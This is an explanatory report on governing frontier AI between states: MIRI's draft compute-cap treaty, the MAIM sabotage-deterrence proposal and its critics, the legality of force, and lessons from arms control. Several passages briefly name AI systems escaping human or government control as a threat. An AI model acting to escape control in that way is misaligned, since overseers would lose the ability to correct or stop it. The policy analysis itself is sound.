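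Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until a dangerous model is closer, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control what people do with finished models as well as how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive inspection. The drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously speed up AI research by much. Models have improved considerably since then, so the simpler inspections in the draft may already be inadequate.

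President Trump's complaint that regulation would help China lead is strongest when a country restrains itself alone, and the drafters largely agree with him about that case. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up. The drafters accept that the United States would lose its lead under a treaty, but they think the danger justifies giving it up.

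They also say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They sketch a path towards it that starts with joint declarations and information exchange, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only then introduces a cap. The United States and China are near the beginning of that path, having announced a channel for AI incidents but not opened it by mid-November 2026.

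## Sabotage and force as a substitute for agreement

A government that fears a rival's AI programme, and has no treaty to limit it, could try to stop it by sabotage or military attack. Refusing to sell the rival chips is a milder way to do the same thing. In 2025 three Americans, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states use the threat of sabotage to keep one another from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

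Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It has four steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence could overpower all the others, or it could lose control of the system. Rivals would see either prospect as a threat to their survival.
2. Rivals can detect such a project, because it needs enormous data centres and its decisive stage would last months or longer.
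3. Rivals can also disrupt it, by means that range from covert interference to open attack.
4. A state that expects rivals to wreck its project will not make a bid for dominance.

### How much a rival's lead would threaten

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would probably not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one blow. The attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, and could never rehearse the operation. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since the rival could smuggle bombs in. The leader in AI therefore still could not safely invade a nuclear power, and other states would have less reason to take extreme measures.

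Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes more from the speed of discovery than from any particular weapon, and that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They also point out that a loss of control would threaten a developer's allies as well as its enemies. Fearon's argument does not address loss of control, because nuclear weapons deter governments but might not deter an AI system that had escaped a government's control.

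Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argues in the same collection that what leaders believe may matter more than who is right. He adds that China might be content to let American companies go first and then copy them. His colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds little sign that either government expects a sudden, decisive shift in power. American officials assume their country is ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest. Governments therefore do not yet seem to have the fear described in the first step of the argument, though they could acquire it quickly.

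### Knowing when to act

A threat needs a *red line*, the point that triggers a response. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing it where large numbers of AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss.

Progress towards automated research is gradual, so a developer could advance in small steps without ever giving a rival a clear reason to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this "salami slicing". It also notes that general improvements, such as in programming, bring a model closer to automating research even if nobody intends that, and that developers themselves cannot reliably predict what their next model will do. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from outside. The proposal would have states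 demand inspections under threat of sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would already need the inspections to monitor whether a line had been crossed, and without that monitoring its threat would not be convincing.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), identifies four difficulties in monitoring a rival's AI progress. Tracking chips and data centres reveals little about better algorithms, which is partly why DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025. A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. AI development is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Spying can also cause a crisis, because an agent who monitors a rival's progress can steal the results.

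Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, Washington sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. Even good intelligence would produce many such false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival makes a real bid in one year out of twenty, and that analysts raise the alarm in 90 per cent of those years and in 10 per cent of the others. Over a century they would raise 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false.

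Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never required exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify their limits through continuing talks, and think that fully automated research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. But an attack on a power grid is unmistakable, and uncertainty about how much damage is too much seems easier to tolerate than uncertainty about whether anything has happened.

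### What sabotage can achieve

Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips has several weak points. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that a capable state could disrupt a frontier project today. Their critics mostly agree but doubt that disruption would stop the project. MIRI notes that developers who discover interference can return to an earlier saved version of the model. In the war games MIRI's author had seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

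The best evidence comes from attempts to stop nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before Iraq was due to start it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who later worked from Iraqi sources, found that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme. The programme had to enrich uranium instead of using a reactor, which was slower, but by 1991 it was close to giving Iraq the ability to build a bomb. Bombing during that year's Gulf War missed much of the programme. UN inspectors found and dismantled it afterwards, using powers that Iraq had accepted in defeat.

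The Osirak strike does not prove that attacks always backfire. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it, though the civil war that began there four years later may have prevented a second attempt.

The Stuxnet computer worm damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. MIRI cites an estimate that it affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A negotiated deal in 2015 cut the programme much further. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and let inspectors verify the results. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019.

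Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The day before the bombing began, Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, had planned to visit it the next day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

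The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 (Sputnik, *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026, a Russian state report). In June, an interim deal between Washington and Tehran raised hopes that inspections would resume (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). By September, the head of the IAEA was complaining of six months with virtually no access (Israel National News, *IAEA*, 2026). That month, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, 2026).

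Iran says that it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further strikes, but that it still honours the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* gives the IAEA's last estimate of the most sensitive stock, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The estimate dates from June 2025, and nobody outside Iran has been able to check it since.

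The strikes clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and they may have delayed a bomb by years. They also left the world knowing much less about what Iran still has. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American pre-emption of Iran's programme. If the comparison holds, a state that attacked a rival's data centres could expect to know less about that rival's AI work afterwards, just when it most needed to know whether the attack had succeeded.

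### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so if that loss is the worst that can happen, the state may as well try.

Some invented numbers show how much sabotage would have to achieve. Let stopping be worth 0 to a state, let the race cost it 1, and let success be worth 20. If *s* is the chance that the project survives sabotage, racing pays as long as

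20 × *s* − 1 > 0

or whenever *s* is above 5 per cent. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time to deter the state. If rivals also promised a punishment worth 9, whether or not the project survived, racing would pay only when *s* was above 50 per cent. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to drift from *denial*, which means making the project fail, towards *punishment*, which could include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Strategists generally regard punishment as more likely to escalate.

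Threats would matter less to a government that doubted it could control a superintelligence, because it would have little to gain from winning the race. For the same reason, it would have little to gain from breaking a treaty.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to race. It could steer that state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. A state that went ahead anyway would also reveal its intentions. They hope only to delay superintelligence for some years, until governments have a more verifiable arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds it implausible that deterrence could do more than slow AI down, but considers a mutual slowdown better than a race.

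Escalation is the more serious worry. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction by making a first strike the normal response to a threat, and he and his RAND colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how a crisis could escalate as each government attacks because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without a doctrine of sabotage, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. A frightened government could indeed attack a data centre without such a doctrine, but announcing one gives a rival's generals a reason to plan for an attack they might otherwise have thought unlikely.

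RAND's researchers would rather make attacks futile. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that each disperse and protect its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry. This is almost the opposite of MAIM, under which data centres must remain vulnerable and states should avoid protecting them in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. If the United States followed RAND's advice while China believed in MAIM, ordinary American precautions could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would have to rest on the threat of missile strikes alone.

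### Self-defence and countermeasures

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The two main exceptions are action that the Security Council authorizes and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack that is plainly imminent. Far fewer accept force against a danger that may arise later. Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Osirak, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

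Training a powerful model is not an armed attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They concede that governments do not yet generally see it that way, but they expect opinion to change as the danger becomes clearer. Under current law, a missile strike on a data centre would almost certainly be illegal unless the model inside were about to take part in an attack, and publicly threatening such a strike would probably be illegal too. The law on covert cyber sabotage is less certain. An operation that destroyed equipment on a large scale could amount to a use of force, but states disagree about how the law treats milder interference.

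*Countermeasures* are normally unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach of an international obligation. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, they must aim to bring the offender back into compliance, be proportionate to the injury and involve no force. A state could, for example, suspend its own duties under a trade agreement. Countermeasures are of little use against frontier training at present, because training a very large model breaks no international obligation. A treaty with a compute cap would create such an obligation. Export controls usually don't need to be justified as countermeasures, since a state is generally free to decide what it sells.

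### Enforcement in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, also allows for disruption, but as a last resort. Members would begin with export controls against countries outside the agreement. If those failed, or if anyone was found to be working towards superintelligence, members would use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and only then other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in Time magazine in 2023, writing that the signatories of a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

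An agreement would remove some of the problems critics find in MAIM. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is a much clearer line than fully automated research, and inspectors could report a violation before anyone had to rely on spies. The accused state would know what it had done and how to fix it. The United States and China would also enforce the limit together, so a strike on a third country would be less likely to start a war between them. Under MAIM they are each other's main targets, and each gains from the other's delay, so neither could be sure that an attack was meant to prevent a catastrophe.

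The draft is weakest in the case where MAIM is also most dangerous, a violation by China or the United States. As under MAIM, the other country would have to either accept the violation or attack a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it might not have long to decide, because the draft leaves existing chips in use and a violator could switch them to forbidden training. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected this as too much to ask, and rely instead on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules.

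The treaty would not bind countries that never joined, and its members cannot give themselves a right to use force that the UN Charter denies them. Without Security Council approval, a strike on an outsider's data centre would have the same legal weakness as the raid on Osirak. An agreement between China and the United States would make approval easier to obtain, because both are permanent members of the Council, but Russia, Britain or France could still veto it.

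## How far the historical cases carry over to AI

No state has yet joined a binding cap on frontier AI training, so forecasts of how such a cap would fare depend on agreements about ships, missiles, gases and other technologies. These forecasts are weak for statistical reasons, and weaker still where AI differs from those technologies in features that affected how the agreements turned out.

### What a few famous cases can show

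Discussions of this subject usually cite the same few cases, such as the naval treaties, the ABM Treaty, the ban on chemical weapons and the ozone regime. People remember these agreements because they collapsed dramatically or succeeded unusually well. Few historians study the maritime safety rules that governments update without much argument. Suppose that 100 agreements face new technology, and that 80 adapt quietly while 20 break down. If historians write about half of the breakdowns and one in twenty of the quiet adaptations, their readers will find ten failures and four successes, which suggests a failure rate of 71 per cent instead of the actual 20 per cent.

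Successes can also mislead, a problem that *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, raises for the belief that a taboo prevents nuclear war. The world has had nuclear weapons for about 80 years, and scholars can study only great-power crises that ended without their use. Even ten peaceful endings would prove little, because if the risk of nuclear use in each crisis were 26 per cent, ten independent crises would still all end peacefully about one time in twenty (0.74<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05).

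It is also hard to separate the effects of fast-changing technology on agreements from those of rivalry. Rivals have kept agreements in areas where technology mattered little, such as the ban on weapons in Antarctica, but armies had little use for weapons there. A cap on frontier training would combine fast-changing technology, strong rivalry and high military value. The few earlier agreements with a similar combination mostly ended badly, and nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

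### What the comparative studies found

*The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) identifies eight traits that successful weapons bans share, counting a ban as successful if states adopted it and it limited the weapon's use. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, is not very effective, or does something armies can do by other means. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, earlier rules exist, the public is concerned, and the states that matter are committed. Most failed bans concerned weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, could do things no other weapon could.

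Rules may stop helping once the technology improves. In 1899 states agreed for five years not to drop explosives from balloons. When they renewed the ban in 1907, aeroplanes existed, and several original parties, including France, Germany, Japan and Russia, did not ratify the renewal.

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, examined a longer list of weapons and arrived at six criteria for how readily a weapon can be regulated: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds, how far it threatens the balance of power, and its notoriety. Watts concedes that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than these criteria. States may also accept rules on how to use a weapon even when they won't accept a ban.

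Both lists have many criteria relative to the number of cases behind them. Crootof bases eight traits on nine kinds of weapon or warfare. Eight yes-or-no traits can combine in 256 ways, so nine cases are too few to tell which traits matter, and Crootof does not try to weight them. Still, both lawyers used their lists to make predictions. Crootof thought a successful ban on autonomous weapons unlikely, and Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, expected no meaningful agreement on specific rules in the immediate future. The stalled talks in Geneva fit both forecasts, even though support for binding rules has grown since 2014, when only five states had called for a ban. But the forecasts were easy to make, since states seldom agree to limit any weapon.

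Scharre and Lamberth catalogued 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The table groups the attempts by their recorded outcome.

| Outcome | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly successful | 28 | Blinding lasers, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons on the seabed |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, bombing of undefended cities, submarine warfare |
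| Short-lived | 3 | Bombs from balloons, limits on fleets between the wars |
| Collapsed in a multipolar world | 3 | Missile defences, intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe |
| Superseded by technology | 1 | Small exploding projectiles |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient rules on arrows and concealed weapons |

The only attempt classed as "superseded by technology" resembles a compute cap because it set a numerical threshold. In 1868, European states banned exploding projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The number went out of date, but states kept to the spirit of the rule and still object to bullets designed to explode inside the body. States can therefore keep to the aim of a rule even after its numerical threshold fails.

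Technology also contributed to some of the other failures. The 1899 ban on poison gas covered only gas from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters in 1915 without technically breaking it. The 1907 rule against bombing "undefended" cities assumed that air defences would work better than they did. Whether an agreement counts as a failure also depends on when it is judged. In 1990, the treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles would both have counted as successes.

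Scharre and Lamberth conclude that arms control works best when states want it and it is feasible. States want it when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, and it is feasible when the rules are clear, few states have to agree, and each can check that the others comply. They also find that rules for a new technology are more likely to last if they address a weapon's purpose instead of technical details that may change. This finding counts against a compute cap, which is a purely technical limit, but their main example is a single agreement, the ban on lasers designed to blind.

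*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines the oversight provisions in 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no such provisions. In others, the parties could only consult one another or report on themselves. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues infer that verification requires rivals to trust each other while also being highly vulnerable to each other.

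These figures call for some caution because the analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026. It counts the SALT agreements of the 1970s as independently verified, although Scharre and Lamberth note that each side relied on its own means, such as satellites. The gap in the 2000s might also partly reflect the treaties of the 1990s, which had already covered chemical weapons and the largest nuclear arsenals. More importantly, the analysis does not report whether agreements with oversight lasted longer, and a forecast for AI depends on that. States may also never use a right to inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a "challenge inspection", which a state can demand when it suspects another of a violation.

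### Frontier AI beside the earlier technologies

Researchers most often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics object that AI is useful throughout the economy, hard to detect, largely in private hands and changing quickly in uncertain directions. Hatz included only works that drew on the nuclear case to make recommendations, so the review cannot show how often researchers tried the comparison and gave it up. Seven differences and similarities seem most relevant to whether a state would act alone.

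**Speed of change.** The compute used to train frontier models grew ten billionfold from 2010 to 2022, according to Lamberth and Scharre. Warships and missiles never changed nearly that fast. Rapid change makes governments more likely to act alone, either to loosen limits or to tighten them, because an old cap soon looks pointless to one government and dangerously generous to another. It also makes unilateral measures go out of date sooner, as the first American chip limits did.

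**Number of capable states.** Developers in the United States and China train most frontier models. Cold War arms control benefited from a similar concentration, since an agreement needed only two governments to work. While the number of capable states stays small, each has less reason to loosen a limit for fear of states outside the agreement. The number may grow. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials, with AI models, which anyone can copy cheaply once a developer releases their trained parameters. Open equivalents appeared 14 months after GPT-3 and 15 months after the image generator DALL·E. But predictions of rapid spread can be wrong. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades, and there are nine today.

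**Private developers.** Governments built and owned the first nuclear weapons, but companies build most frontier AI models. A government can regulate its own companies without a treaty, so private development makes modest tightening at home more likely, as in California. It also makes loosening more likely if a strict cap threatens large revenues. After the United States joined the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for restricting industry under an international agreement. However, the chemical companies had substitutes to sell. An AI company under a cap could sell narrower products, but nobody knows whether these would earn as much.

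**Chip supply.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a parallel between advanced chips and nuclear material. Both have civilian and military uses, require heavy investment, can be counted and come from a few suppliers. These traits help a treaty, but they also let the suppliers' governments restrict access without one. This leads to more unilateral restrictions, mainly against rivals. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a restriction can work even if some chips get through, because a developer needs a large number at once. But cutting off a country may weaken the suppliers' power, since it gives that country more reason to build its own chip industry.

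**Verification.** Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, so a cap on training is easier to check than most rules about AI. Checking what a model can do is much harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour in advance. A developer can also change software after the inspectors leave. Physical checks on large training runs would make states less likely to loosen their limits. If better algorithms made dangerous training possible on small clusters, states would become suspicious of each other and more likely to loosen them.

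**Military value.** States have largely given up poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but also far more useful. Frontier AI's potential value therefore makes states more likely to loosen limits on it. Uncertainty about that value adds to the pressure, because a government may refuse to give up something that could later prove decisive. States sometimes accept limits more readily before their armies depend on a weapon. This favours setting a cap above the level of existing models rather than at MIRI's much lower level, but a higher cap would also permit more dangerous training.

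**An irreversible breakout.** When the Soviet Union built its forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, the United States had years to object. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* warns that some AI failures could be "one-way doors", such as autonomous agents that escape human direction. If a short violation could bring permanent dominance or a loss of control, retaliation would come too late to deter it. Fear of being second would then make countries more likely to loosen their own restrictions or resort to sabotage.

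The early nuclear age gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be permanent. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Toby Ord, as Hatz reports, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key AI ideas would leak even under comparable security, leaving rivals close behind. These points would offer little reassurance if the danger were an AI system that nobody controlled.

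These effects cannot be combined into a single score, because the comparative studies do not weight them and some features have effects in both directions. The evidence does suggest that states can sustain tighter restrictions more easily when they burden a rival than when they burden the state's own best developers.

### Three forecasts and what would count against them

The expectation that AI agreements will fail as past arms limits did rests mainly on the poor record of limits on weapons that states considered uniquely effective. Lena Trabucco, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, is less pessimistic about AI weapons. She places them between expanding bullets, where weak enforcement leaves the law fragile, and chemical weapons, where strong institutions and a taboo support the law. Frontier training is probably harder to limit than many individual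 weapons because it could improve many of them at once.

Wan and colleagues hope that willing states can go ahead without the major military powers, as they did with the cluster munitions treaty. The states behind that treaty set a deadline and allowed votes, and it eventually gained 111 signatories. A similar coalition could create a norm against some military uses of AI, but it could do little about frontier training if the United States and China did not join.

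More specifically, the forecast is that if the two countries adopt a binding cap while each expects frontier AI to be militarily decisive, and neither allows effective inspection, at least one will leave, break or openly reinterpret the cap within five years. Five years is a bold guess, since the interwar naval limits lasted about thirteen years and the ABM Treaty thirty, but better algorithms would quickly make an unchanged cap less restrictive. If both countries still obeyed the cap after five years and had lowered it at least once, that would count against the forecast.

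Optimists who think AI agreements can copy the ozone regime also look to arms control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the nuclear and chemical treaties the strongest precedents, because they combine legal duties with inspection. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The ozone case had no such condition. A cap that froze an American lead would probably draw the same objection from China as the Baruch Plan did from Moscow.

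So the ozone forecast depends on favourable politics as well as a good procedure. It assumes that leading developers can earn about as much under a common limit as without one, that no major power thinks the limit locks in a rival's lead, and that the parties can lower the limit by a vote that binds them all. Under those conditions, the parties will tighten the limit when tests show it has become too loose, and national action will mostly go further than the treaty requires. The forecast would look wrong if the conditions held but the parties didn't lower the limit at either of their first two scheduled reviews, even though their own experts called it too loose. If Washington or Beijing refused to accept a binding vote, that would instead show that the ozone model was unattainable.

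One objection is that AI is too unlike the historical cases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that none fits perfectly. It also notes that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build, and that AI may not allow that much time. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because it can teach us why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* similarly compares specific cooperation problems instead of whole technologies.

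If AI is unique, as some claim, the traits that helped earlier agreements should not help AI agreements. AI agreements that states adopt with few parties, clear rules, workable checks and little military sacrifice should last no longer than the other AI agreements they adopt. If such agreements consistently last longer over the next decade, that would count against the claim. The US–China incident channel and the Geneva talks offer an early, partial comparison. The channel has only two parties and requires neither to give up a weapon, while the talks involve many countries and weapons already in use. If the channel is working by the end of 2028 and the talks have again produced nothing binding, both cases will fit the pattern of earlier agreements.
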